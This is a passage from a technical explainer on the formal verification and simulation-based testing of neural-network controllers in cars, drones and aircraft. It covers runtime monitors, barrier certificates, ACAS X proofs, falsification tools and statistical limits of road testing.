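Mitsch and colleagues proved this distance sufficient for their robots, and the stop-sign example of Fulton and colleagues contains the same inequality in another form. At 20 m/s on a dry road, the distance is 37.8 m. The worst the network can do in the next half second is accelerate. The car then covers 10.2 m and reaches 21 m/s, which leaves 27.6 m, exactly the distance it needs to stop from that speed.

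The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights or size, so it would still hold if a random number generator replaced the network.

A shield is a milder version that rejects or changes single actions instead of handing over control. For the braking car, it might block acceleration but let the network steer. In *Road Runner*, Fulton and colleagues tried to teach a network trained behind a shield to avoid unsafe states by penalising it whenever it attempted an unsafe action. The penalties did not achieve this, and the network performed worse overall, so it still needed the shield.

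In the traditional design, the safe controller never gives control back once it has taken over, so a car that it stopped for a pedestrian would never resume its trip. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) retrain the network during operation and let it regain control. They tested this on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas.

The monitor can compute the car's reachable set while the car is driving instead of using a fixed formula, as in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022). The monitor in that paper switches to the safe controller if the set touches an obstacle or the reachable set of another vehicle.

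Full braking is easy to analyse, but a group of aircraft flying close together has no such simple way out. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, therefore dropped the requirement that someone verify the backup controller in advance. In the braking car, a version of their idea would work like this:

1. The network proposes its next action.
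2. The backup controller writes out a complete plan for what would follow, such as braking and steering until the car stops.
3. A checker tests the action and the plan together against the model.
4. If they pass, the car stores the plan and carries out the action. If they fail, it carries out the last plan that passed.

The backup can now be a neural network too, because the car never relies on a plan that the checker hasn't tested. Mehmood and colleagues proved the architecture safe and applied it to groups of F-16 aircraft, where it prevented collisions even though the neural controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

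All these designs need a safe state that the system can reach. A car that has stopped in a motorway lane satisfies passive safety, but a lorry can still hit it, and an aeroplane can't stop in flight.

They also need d. If the network that reads the camera images misses the pedestrian, the monitor treats the road as empty and leaves the driving network in control. Adding a radar would help. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that if two components each fail with a probability of at most 1/n, independently, both fail together with a probability of at most 1/n². If the camera and the radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. But if just 1% of the camera's misses have a cause that also defeats the radar, such as a parked van in the way, the joint rate is at least one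 in 100,000, ten times as high.

### Checking the model while driving

The Simplex proof assumed a braking rate that does not hold on a wet road. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method that turns a verified model into a runtime monitor that checks whether the real system still behaves as the model allows.

*Slow Down, Move Over* explains how the proof and the monitor work together. The proof is done in advance and shows that every state the model can reach from a permitted starting state is safe. During operation, the monitor checks whether the model allows the step from one measured state to the next. If so, the proof covers the new state too.

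In the braking car's model, full braking slows the car by at least 4 m/s every half second. Suppose the car brakes fully at 20 m/s and is still going 18 m/s half a second later. This is impossible in the model, so the monitor raises an alarm. Whether the alarm helps depends on how much room is left. If the brakes first took hold 60 m from the pedestrian, the car has 50.5 m left and needs 40.5 m to stop. If the car waited as long as the dry-road rule permits, the brakes took hold at 25 m, so it has 15.5 m left and will hit the pedestrian at 14 m/s.

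An engineer writing a check like this by hand might forget an assumption or test a slightly different condition from the one the proof needs. ModelPlex derives the check from the model and proves that it tests that condition. The same monitor can also test the controller's decisions before they take effect, as a Simplex monitor does.

Real measurements are inexact. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems that sensors can observe only in part. With a speedometer accurate to 0.5 m/s, for example, a reading of 16.4 m/s after half a second of braking is compatible with the model, but 18 m/s isn't.

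The monitor can only compare readings with other readings, though. If the camera network never reports the pedestrian, the readings describe a car on an empty road and fit the model perfectly. Zheng and colleagues add that some properties can't be monitored at all, because they depend on hidden physical states or on the future. A monitor can detect that a pedestrian has started running, but not that they are about to.

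### A function that stays below zero

A barrier certificate proves safety for unlimited time by assigning a number B(x) to every state x. It has to meet three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 in every starting state.
2. B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0 now, then B(x) ≤ 0 after one more turn of the loop.

No run of the system can then reach an unsafe state, because B would have to rise above zero on the way. For continuous motion with the equation dx/dt = f(x), a common form of the third condition is

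(dB/dx) · f(x) ≤ 0,

which means that B never increases as the system moves.

Take the network that slows a car towards 8.5 m/s by commanding a deceleration of 2(v − 8.5) ten times a second. In the previous section, the crudest reachability method ended up with a range of speeds 1,800 m/s wide after five seconds. Suppose that any speed above 11 m/s is unsafe, and let

B(v) = (v − 8.5)² − 4.

The car starts at 10 to 10.2 m/s, where B is at most 1.7² − 4 = −1.11. Above 11 m/s, B is greater than 2.25. Each turn of the loop changes v to 0.8v + 1.7, which moves v a fifth of the way toward 8.5, so B can't increase. The speed therefore never exceeds 10.5 m/s, however long the car drives.

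A trained network would follow the formula only approximately. Suppose its command is always within e m/s² of the formula. If the speed starts within 2 m/s of 8.5 m/s, then after one turn it is within 1.6 + 0.1e m/s of 8.5 m/s, which is still within 2 m/s if e is at most 4. So a network verifier has to show only that the network's output is within 4 m/s² of the formula for speeds between 6.5 and 10.5 m/s. This requires analyzing one pass through a network with one input, instead of 50 passes in a row.

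The invariant in the small braking proof served the same purpose, with B = v²/(2b) − d. For more complicated systems, finding B is the hard part. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes how to train a neural network to be the certificate. The network is trained on sample states, then a solver checks the conditions over all states, and the process repeats if the candidate fails. A candidate that passes is valid even though it was trained only on samples, because the solver has checked every state. If no candidate passes, the system may still be safe.

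Related certificates give probabilistic guarantees. Suppose V is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and has an expected value that never rises from one step to the next. Then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most V's starting value. If V starts at 0.001, that probability is at most 0.1%.

The solver's check relies on full knowledge of the model, so a wrong equation of motion can make a certificate worthless. The speed controller read v directly, but a controller that works from camera images may respond differently to two images taken in the same state. The third condition then has to hold for every image the camera could take, and nobody has a model that defines which images those are.

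### Fitting the parts together

Contracts let engineers verify each component separately and then combine the results. Zheng and colleagues emphasise that this combination needs its own proof, because each component's guarantee must imply what the next component assumes.

This is easy to get wrong. Suppose the perception contract guarantees that the reported distance is within 2 m of the true one, and the control contract allows half a second for the brakes. The car should then start braking when the reported distance falls to 37 m. But the perception contract only covers the distance at the moment the camera took the image. If the network needs 0.1 s to process the image, the car has moved another 2 m, and a reported distance of 37 m can mean a true distance of 33 m. The car can then hit the pedestrian even though both components meet their contracts, because the threshold should have been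 39 m. To catch such mismatches, Zheng and colleagues want every interface to specify the units, coordinate system, time and uncertainty of the data that passes through it.

Contracts can also depend on one another. The perception component may guarantee its accuracy only below 20 m/s, while the controller guarantees to stay below 20 m/s only if the perception component reads the speed-limit signs correctly. A proof can avoid circularity by starting from a parked car and proceeding one time step at a time, because the car's current speed depends on signs it read earlier.

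When nobody can specify a component fully, engineers can work backwards from the whole car's safety to what that component must do. Dalrymple and colleagues describe techniques that infer these requirements, called contracts, automatically. With perfect timing, the braking car at 20 m/s must detect a stationary pedestrian only by the time they are 35 m away. It doesn't matter if the network briefly loses them at 80 m, or reports 60 m when the true distance is 90 m. This requirement is much weaker than recognising every pedestrian in every image, but nobody can yet prove that a network meets it.

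In practice, the perception contract relies on error bounds estimated from data, and the result for the whole car is a probability. If perception violates its contract on at most 1% of approaches to a pedestrian and the brakes violate theirs on at most 0.1%, one or both fail on at most 1.1% of approaches, whether or not the failures are independent. Zheng and colleagues insist that engineers keep track of the assumptions behind these figures, such as daylight, when combining them.

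Even with a weak perception contract, the division saves work. If the manufacturer replaces the network, it has to re-establish only that contract, as long as the new network meets the same interface requirements.

### A proof about aircraft

Fulton and colleagues count aircraft collision avoidance among the areas where proofs of this kind have worked. ACAS X, developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration, warns pilots of a possible collision and advises them to climb or descend. The advice comes from a large table computed in advance. The ACAS Xu networks replace a similar table for unmanned aircraft. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked out when each piece of advice is safe under stated assumptions, and proved the result with a theorem prover. They then compared their results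 with the advice the real system gave.

A simplified case shows what such a result looks like. Suppose two aircraft must stay at least 500 feet apart horizontally or 100 feet apart vertically. They are approaching head-on at the same height, and the system tells one pilot to climb at 25 feet per second. If the pilot pulls up at 8 feet per second squared, the aircraft takes 3.1 seconds to reach that climb rate and gains 39 feet. The remaining 61 feet take another 2.4 seconds. The advice is safe if at least 5.6 seconds remain before the horizontal distance falls below 500 feet, or 10.6 seconds if the pilot takes five seconds to respond. A formula of this kind covers every distance and closing speed.

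The comparison produced counterexamples, situations where the version of ACAS X then under development gave advice that conflicted with the theorem. These don't necessarily end in a collision, since the system can change its advice a moment later. But they gave the developers specific cases to examine, and finding them didn't depend on a simulator happening to produce the right encounter.

Aircraft are unusually well suited to formal verification because the sky contains few obstacles and aircraft report their altitude by radio, so the system doesn't have to recognise them in an image. The proof still needs assumptions about how the other aircraft flies and how quickly the pilot responds.

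### A drone among unknown obstacles

Some proofs cover a whole family of environments. *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, by Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, examines whether any permitted arrangement of obstacles, no-fly zones and altitude limits could make a drone that follows a fixed flight rule fail its mission.

The method treats the arrangement of obstacles as an unknown in the equations. A solver searches for an arrangement and a flight that together violate the requirements. If it finds such a pair, engineers have a counterexample that includes the position of every obstacle. If it can show that none exists, the mission is safe in every arrangement the model allows.

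There are about 1.3 × 10^15 ways to place three one-cell obstacles in a space of 100 by 100 by 20 cells. Simulating them all at a million per second would take about 42 years, but a single query to the solver covers them all.

The guarantee holds only if the space is bounded, the engineers fix the maximum number of obstacles and no-fly zones, and the drone moves in discrete steps while its battery runs down. If the limit is three obstacles, the proof doesn't cover a fourth. The proof is also only about the mission plan, not the drone's perception, so it can't rule out a crash into a tree that the drone failed to detect.

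### Guarantees relative to a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues want to apply this kind of reasoning to advanced AI in general. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee relative to the model. The guarantee can be a proof that a bad event never happens or an upper limit on its probability. For a self-driving car, they propose modeling the scenarios it will meet and using runtime monitors to check the models' assumptions. Outside those scenarios, a backup system would maintain a smaller set of safety rules under weaker assumptions about the environment.

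They also give a simple formula for the risk that the world model is wrong. If that probability is at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

An ε of one in a million guarantees safety with a probability of only 97.6% over the 24,000 decisions of a 20-minute journey. To bring the risk below one in a million per journey, ε would have to be about 4 × 10^−11.

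In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that such guarantees will at best be about simplified and uncertain representations of the world. One of his examples is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers verified its onboard software, but nobody proved anything about the physical process of landing. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes these objections and replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is accurate as long as the temperature stays below 50.

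This is the condition W ⊆ H again, and it is a good answer wherever someone can justify the limit, as may be possible for a minimum braking rate. The reply's own example, a table-tennis robot trained in simulation, is less convincing. The robot beats most human players, but its developers approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and nobody has proved how far the springs can differ from the rubber. The reply suggests monitoring the difference during play and switching to a backup if it grows too large.

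Dickson also doubts that anyone can guarantee a failure rate of 0%. Agustin Martinez Suñe answers that the proposal doesn't need such a guarantee, since the specification can allow a stated probability of harm. This corrects the description of the proposal, but the guarantee still depends on the model, because a bound on a probability can be as wrong as the distribution it is calculated from.

The reply's argument about short-lived guarantees is stronger. With black-box Simplex, the verifier only has to check a couple of steps ahead, far enough to show that the backup can still recover. The car repeats this check as it drives, so a series of short guarantees can cover a long journey.

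The reply concedes that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their differences average out over large numbers. Crossing a street depends on individual behaviour, yet the same essay lists autonomous vehicles among current or near-future applications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including a whole set of possible human behaviours in the model and proving safety for each. Mitsch and colleagues did this with obstacles of limited speed, which made the car very cautious.

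### When AI writes the proofs

Proofs used to require a great deal of specialist labour, but AI is reducing the amount needed. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme to build tools that large groups of AI agents can use to produce verified software and control systems. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's 2026 thesis, includes barrier functions and learned certificates among the evidence these tools should handle.

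A separate program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that such a checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of code. Zheng and colleagues recommend a loop in which an AI model proposes a candidate, a checker tests it, and any counterexample goes back to the model. For the braking car, the model might first propose the invariant d > 0. The checker would reject it, since a car travelling at 20 m/s, 1 m from the pedestrian, satisfies it and then crashes. That counterexample suggests the invariant has to involve speed, and a few attempts later the model might arrive at d > v²/(2b).

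The same loop can check control software. If an AI model translates a verified controller into the code that runs in the car, a checker can compare that translation with the original, so nobody has to prove that the model always translates correctly.

Proofs that take little effort would make it practical to verify many variants of a system, such as one for every combination of tyres, load and brake wear, and to verify them again after every software update. They can also make learned certificates useful, since engineers can use training to search for a function they could not write by hand.

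A proof checker accepts a correct proof about a dry road even if the car is driving on a wet one. It also accepts theorems that hold only because their assumptions exclude the cases that matter. Suppose an AI model adds the assumptions that every pedestrian is more than 50 m away and that every pedestrian is less than 40 m away. No situation with a pedestrian satisfies both, so "the car never hits a pedestrian" follows, and the proof is valid. Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

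Software is an easier place to start. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) describes the programme's expansion from a focus on cyber-physical control to include software and hardware verification. ARIA attributes the change to unexpectedly fast progress in AI and the need to have an effect sooner, rather than to any failure with physical systems. A verified firewall was one candidate for a first demonstration. Engineers can completely describe the possible forms of the data packets it receives, but nobody can completely describe what a system might encounter on a street.

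Even critics of guaranteed safe AI see value in verified software. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build such software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

AI can also help with the world model. The reply to Dickson describes assistants that suggest additions to a model and generate surprising examples, so that people notice what they left out. Such an assistant might have suggested a rolling roadblock before a Waymo car met one, but it could not have shown that nothing else was missing from the model.

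## How simulation searches for failures

Engineers can test the braking car in simulation without describing its network, its brakes and the street in mathematics that a verifier can handle, which a proof would require. A simulator takes one course of disturbances x, runs the car's own software on a modelled street and returns the resulting history f(x). The search treats the system as a black box, meaning it uses only the inputs and outputs, so the software can be a sealed file from a supplier and the network can have billions of parameters.

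The drawback of testing is that it cannot show that a system is safe. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan define falsification as a best-effort search for a counterexample. If the search finds one, the system is unsafe, at least in the simulator. If it finds none, the search may have missed a failure.

### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues divide this kind of testing into three tasks:

| Task | Formula | For the braking car |
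|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ | Any collision at all |
| Most-likely-failure analysis | Maximise p(x) such that f(x) ∉ ψ | The most ordinary course of events that ends in a collision |
| Failure probability estimation | P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}] | The share of approaches to a pedestrian that end in a collision |

Here f(x) ∉ ψ means that the run violates the safety property, and p(x) is the probability density of the disturbances x in that run. 1{…} equals 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise, so its average E over all disturbances is the probability of failure.

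Falsification alone can return failures that nobody can fix. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment. A simulator can nearly always produce such a crash, so engineers want to know which failures are likely. That requires a model of p, which is difficult to build because it involves estimating how people and weather behave.

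As an example of failure probability estimation, the same paper quotes results for ACAS X, the aircraft collision-avoidance system from the previous section, and TCAS, the older system it was designed to replace. In one set of about 75 million simulated encounters, the probability that two aircraft came dangerously close was 0.044% with TCAS and 0.036% with ACAS X.

### How close a run came to failing

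If failures are rare, nearly every run with randomly chosen disturbances will pass, and a pass alone doesn't indicate what to try next. Most tools therefore compute the margin by which a run satisfied or violated the property. This number, called robustness, is positive if the property was satisfied and negative if it was violated.

To compute it, engineers write the property in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Suppose the car must stay at least 2 m from the pedestrian for five seconds. In signal temporal logic this is

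G[0,5] (d ≥ 2),

where G stands for "globally", or always. The robustness is the smallest margin at any moment:

ρ = the minimum of d(t) − 2 for t from 0 to 5 seconds.

In two simulated runs on a dry road, a car is travelling at 20 m/s with a pedestrian standing 40 m ahead. In run A, the car starts to brake after the usual half second. In run B, glare delays the detection by another 0.2 seconds.

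| Time | Gap in run A | Gap in run B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m | 40 m |
| 1 s | 21 m | 20.4 m |
| 2 s | 9 m | 6.8 m |
| 3 s | 5 m | 1.2 m |
| 4 s | 5 m | 1 m |
| Robustness | +3 | −1 |

Run A passes with 3 m to spare. Run B violates the property by 1 m, although the car never touches the pedestrian.

A few rules extend the score to any formula. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Eventually" takes the largest score over the period, and "always" takes the smallest.

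The score can also fail to show that a search is getting closer to a failure. One standard test requires that if a car's engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute, its speed stays below 35 for the first four seconds. A run breaks this rule if the engine stays below 3,000 but the car reaches 35 in that time. In a run where the engine reaches 4,000 and the speed reaches 25, the score is the larger of two margins, 1,000 for the engine and 10 for the speed. Raising the speed to 30 brings the car closer to the speed limit, but the score stays at 1,000. For properties about gears, the score stays the same over large regions and then jumps, because a gearbox is in either first gear or second.

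### Falsification by optimisation

Tools can search for a failure by making the score ρ as small as possible. In the usual loop, described in *D4+* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025), a tool chooses the inputs, runs the simulation and computes the score, then lets an optimisation algorithm choose the next inputs. Many optimisers use the gradient to find the direction in which a function falls fastest, but a black box doesn't supply a gradient. Falsification tools therefore rely on methods that need only the scores.

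Simulated annealing is one of the oldest. For the braking car it would work like this:

1. Start with some course of disturbances, such as run A, with a score of +3.
2. Change it slightly at random. A 0.1-second delay from glare, for example, lowers the score to +1.
3. If the new score is below zero, stop and report the counterexample.
4. If the new score is lower than the old one, keep the change. If it is higher by Δ, keep the change with probability exp(−βΔ).
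5. Go back to step 2, and gradually increase β.

With β at 1, the search has a 37% chance of accepting a change that makes the run 1 m safer, and a 5% chance of accepting one that makes it 3 m safer. Accepting some of these changes prevents the search from getting stuck. For example, small changes to the glare may not lead to a failure, but a wet road would. As β grows, the search accepts fewer changes that make the run safer and concentrates on the most dangerous region it has found.

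Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues use optimisation to look for attacks. A malicious driver leads a line of cars with adaptive cruise control and tries to make the cars behind crash into each other without hitting the attacker's car. In an earlier version, the attacker followed a fixed pattern, such as stop-and-go driving, and the optimiser adjusted only a few numbers. In the newer version, the optimiser chooses how hard to brake or accelerate at every moment, and it found manoeuvres that the fixed patterns excluded. But this makes the search space much larger. Ten levels of braking and acceleration at each of 20 moments give 10^20 possible manoeuvres.

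### A learning algorithm that chooses the disturbances

Adaptive stress testing, the method of Lee and colleagues, builds up the disturbances one time step at a time. It uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Here the algorithm controls the environment, and its reward has three parts:

- At every step, it receives log p, where p is the probability of the disturbance it chose.
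- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends safely, it loses an amount equal to the miss distance, which is how far the run was from a failure.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total reward is higher for more likely sequences of events. Suppose one collision requires three independent events, each with a probability of 1 in 10, and another requires a single event with a probability of 1 in 50. The logarithms add up to −6.9 for the first collision and −3.9 for the second, so the second earns a higher reward. Once the algorithm has found a failure, it can increase its reward only by finding a more likely one.

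Many simulators don't let an outside program read or set their internal state. Lee and colleagues had this problem with ACAS X, which they received from the US Federal Aviation Administration as a compiled file. They let the algorithm choose only the seeds, the numbers that start the simulator's random number generator. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same flight, so the algorithm can return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led there.

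The learning method is Monte Carlo tree search, which stores the seeds it has tried as branches of a tree. In each simulated flight, it follows known branches, preferring those that have led to high rewards or that it has rarely tried, and sometimes adds a new one. After it leaves the tree, it picks seeds at random until the flight ends, then updates its reward estimate for every branch it followed.

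### Stress testing ACAS X

Lee and colleagues tested a development version of ACAS X on 100 encounters between two aircraft. They drew the starting positions from a statistical model based on radar recordings of US airspace, and chose situations likely to lead to a close approach. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The algorithm controlled how the pilots flew when they weren't following the system's advice. They ran 2,000 iterations of each encounter, or 200,000 simulated flights in all.

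The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100 encounters. In the other 82, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether one was impossible or the search had missed it.

In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude at a bad moment. In one, ACAS X told a pilot to climb. During the five seconds before the pilot responded, the two aircraft crossed in altitude, so the pilot began the climb from below the other aircraft. ACAS X then reversed its advice, but the response came too late, and the aircraft had a near mid-air collision 36 seconds into the encounter. This example is useful to a developer because every step is plausible and the timing is precise.

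Other failures were less informative. In one encounter, one aircraft turned at about 1.5 times the standard rate while the other descended steeply, a combination that Lee and colleagues call operationally very rare. But the model gave this encounter a probability density about 12 times as high as that of the encounter where the aircraft crossed in altitude. The densities aren't strictly comparable because the encounters differed in length. Even so, a search for the "most likely" failure depends heavily on how well the model describes real pilots.

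Lee and colleagues reported their results to the ACAS X developers and also built a version of the method that runs two systems side by side on the same seeds and rewards the algorithm when one fails and the other doesn't. A car maker could use the same approach after a software update to find situations that the old version handled but the new one doesn't. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the basic method for use with ships.

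### The 2026 falsification competition

ARCH-COMP, the competition that compares verification tools for neural network controllers, also has a falsification category. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight tools with random search. Each tool gets ten attempts to break each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt.

One requirement concerns a car with an automatic gearbox. The tool controls the throttle and the brake, and it has to push the speed above 120 within 20 seconds. In the version where the inputs could change only at fixed times, some of the results were:

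| Tool | How it searches | Successful attempts | Average simulations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Picks inputs at random | 0 of 10 | – |
| ATheNA | Simulated annealing with hints from engineers | 0 of 10 | – |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Bayesian optimisation | 5 of 10 | 1,132 |
| ForeSee | Tree search over the parts of the formula | 8 of 10 | 473 |
| CRLFal | Reinforcement learning | 10 of 10 | 31 |
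| GLLMPro | A large language model (GPT-5) | 10 of 10 | 1 |

The failures are in a tiny part of the search space. The car exceeds 120 only when the throttle is almost fully open nearly all the time and the brake is released, and none of 15,000 random simulations came close enough to that combination to cause a failure. GLLMPro, which gives a language model the requirement and the names of the inputs, found a failure on its first simulation in every attempt.

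The ranking was different for gear changes. For the requirement that the car stay in first gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it, random search needed 21 simulations on average and GLLMPro needed 36. Khandait and colleagues do not name a best method overall.

The steam condenser's requirement is that a neural network keep the pressure between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a run. In 2025 a tool called FReaK broke this requirement in all ten attempts, with an average of 45 simulations. FReaK did not enter in 2026, and none of the tools with results for the condenser that year broke the requirement, even though the controller can violate it.

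Part-X, a method in the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox, tries to make searches that find no failure more informative by estimating what share of the inputs cause one. But for a requirement about second gear, its 95% confidence interval for that share was zero to zero, even though Part-X had found failures in all ten attempts. Random search needed 74 simulations on average to break the same requirement, which suggests that roughly one input in 74 causes a failure. Khandait and colleagues publish these intervals without an in-depth analysis.

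### Language models as falsifiers

In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) studied this approach in more detail with their tool LLM-Falsifier. The language model receives the requirement and the names of the inputs and outputs. After each simulation, it also receives the robustness score, samples of the output, and the moment that determined the score, and then proposes the next input.

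The researchers ran GPT-5 mini on 21 requirements from the 2025 competition, with at most 100 simulations per attempt instead of 1,500. It ranked first on 14 of them, including two ties. It found a failure in the first simulation of every attempt on six requirements and never found one on four others.

| Requirement | Random search | FReaK | LLM-Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays at or below 120 for 20 s | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (4.8) | 10 of 10 (1.0) |
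| Low engine speed implies low car speed | 10 of 10 (74.4) | 10 of 10 (7.4) | 10 of 10 (3.3) |
| First gear lasts at least 2.5 s | 1 of 10 (923) | 10 of 10 (8.7) | 0 of 10 |
| The gap between the last two of five cars keeps recovering | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (176.7) | 5 of 10 (58.6) |
| Condenser pressure stays between 87 and 87.5 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (45.1) | 0 of 10 |

The figures in brackets are the average number of simulations in successful attempts. FReaK uses some of the mathematics of verification. It learns a simplified model of the system from simulations, computes that model's reachable set, and solves for the behaviour with the lowest robustness. It then checks the result in the real simulator. LLM-Falsifier relies more on the meaning of words. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, was first given only numbered inputs and scores. It needed 25 simulations on average to exceed the speed limit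 and failed in one attempt of ten. When it was also given the names "throttle", "brake" and "speed" and the text of the requirement, it needed 1.4 simulations on average and succeeded in every attempt.

This helps most when engineers understand the variables and simulations are slow. GPT-5 mini took about 82 seconds per iteration on the gearbox model. If a simulation takes one second, random search can run 1,500 of them in the time LLM-Falsifier takes for about 18 iterations. If a simulation takes an hour, the extra 82 seconds hardly matter. Stronger models will probably increase the advantage, since GPT-5 mini usually did better than the two weaker models tested. On one requirement about all five cars, it succeeded in all ten attempts, while one of the weaker models succeeded once and the other never did.

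### Tests from traffic rules and crash reports

All these searches start from a simulator in which someone has already decided what can vary. Language models can also help make that decision. Zheng and colleagues describe TARGET, a system that generates tests from traffic law. A language model translates each rule into a small formal language, and a checker rejects translations that break that language's grammar. Conventional software then finds a suitable stretch of road and fills in the speeds and positions. The car passes the test if it obeys the rule.

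Another system, SAFE, starts from accident reports, including their sketches of the road. A language model extracts who was involved, how they moved and what the conditions were, and the software turns this into a scenario that engineers can replay or vary. A report about a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a van could become hundreds of tests with different distances, speeds and lighting.

Zheng and colleagues give no success rates for either system, so it is hard to judge how often the translations are right. The sources also leave gaps, because crash reports cover only accidents that have happened and traffic law covers only situations that legislators thought of.

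### What coverage measures show

Because a search can't prove safety, engineers need a rule for when to stop. Many use coverage, a measure of how much of the space of possibilities the tests have explored.

One measure described by Corso and colleagues puts a grid over the disturbances and asks how far each grid point is from the nearest test. With grid spacing δ, the coverage is

1 − the average of min(distance to the nearest test, δ) / δ.

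Suppose engineers test the car with a pedestrian at 10, 20, 30 and 40 m. These four tests cover 100% of a grid with points every 10 m, but only 13% of a grid with points every metre. They would miss a failure that occurs only between 33 and 35 m. A finer grid helps, but ten kinds of disturbance with ten values each already require 10 billion tests for full coverage.

Engineers can measure coverage of the system's states instead, but many states may be impossible to reach, so coverage may never approach 100%. For this case, Corso and colleagues describe a rule that stops testing when new tests no longer raise coverage much. Coverage may level off because the tests have reached every reachable state, or because the search keeps returning to the same ones.

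For neural networks, researchers proposed neuron coverage, the share of the network's units that at least one test has switched on. The two-unit network from the section on checking neural networks shows how little this can mean. Its output is

y = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x − 1),

for inputs x between −2 and 2. A single test at x = 2 switches on both units, so neuron coverage is 100%. Suppose y must never fall below 1. The test passes, because y is 2 there, but the network violates the requirement for every x below zero, which is half of all inputs. Larger networks have the same problem in practice. Zheng and colleagues cite research showing that higher neuron coverage does not necessarily lead to finding more faults.

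They would instead measure coverage by whether the tests have included each kind of road user, each known hazard, and conditions close to the limits in the contracts, such as a perception error of almost 2 m. This measure is closer to what engineers care about, but it depends on a list of hazards that may be incomplete.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that passing a hard test generally doesn't guarantee that self-driving software will pass easier ones. Hardware engineers commonly assume this guarantee, which lets them run far fewer tests, but eight autopilots failed to satisfy the properties such testing relies on. A car might stop for someone running across the road and still hit someone walking, because its network mistakes the slower person for part of the background.

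### Failures that exist in only one world

Some of the failures that a search finds exist only in the simulator. In several ACAS X encounters, the pilot manoeuvred in the opposite direction to the system's advice for the whole response delay before complying. Lee and colleagues point out that pilots don't normally fly like this. It happened because the simulator kept generating the pilots' ordinary movements at random until they responded to the advice.

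Even two set-ups of the same simulator can give different results. Khandait and colleagues reran the submitted counterexamples on a separate platform and couldn't confirm some of them. One tool, FalCAuN, checks the system only at certain moments, so it can miss what happens in between. In another case, the rules required a throttle angle below 61.2 degrees. The tests used angles below the limit but so close to it that the results file rounded them to exactly 61.2, and the checker rejected them as invalid.

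Engineers can catch false failures by repeating each failure under more realistic conditions. ARIsTEO, another competition entrant, does this for simulations that take hours. It searches a fast approximation, then runs each failure on the full simulator. If the failure disappears, ARIsTEO uses the result to improve the approximation. A car maker could likewise repeat a simulated failure on a test track with a dummy pedestrian.

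Failures that occur only in the real world are harder to deal with, because the search finds no example of them to test again. The ACAS X simulator gave the aircraft perfect sensors, so it could not produce a collision caused by a noisy measurement. Its simulated pilots always obeyed after five seconds, or three for later advice, so it could not show what happens when a pilot takes eight seconds or ignores the advice. Lee and colleagues suggest adding random sensor errors and pilot responses in future work, but this would fix only the omissions they already know about.

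## How much testing would be enough

A search for failures deliberately picks dangerous situations, so its results don't tell engineers how often the car would fail in ordinary traffic. To estimate that, they need trials that resemble the traffic the car will actually meet. Suppose each trial is one mile of such driving, and the car has the same small probability F of failing on every mile, whatever happened on the miles before. The probability that it drives n miles without a failure is

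(1 − F)^n ≈ e^(−nF).

This probability falls to 5% when nF is about 3. If F were above 3/n, a clean record of n miles would have less than a 5% chance, so statisticians conclude with 95% confidence that F is below 3/n. The earlier limit of 0.3% for 1,000 recorded hard stops came from the same reasoning.

The rule covers only perfect records. One failure raises the limit to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

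### Three billion hours

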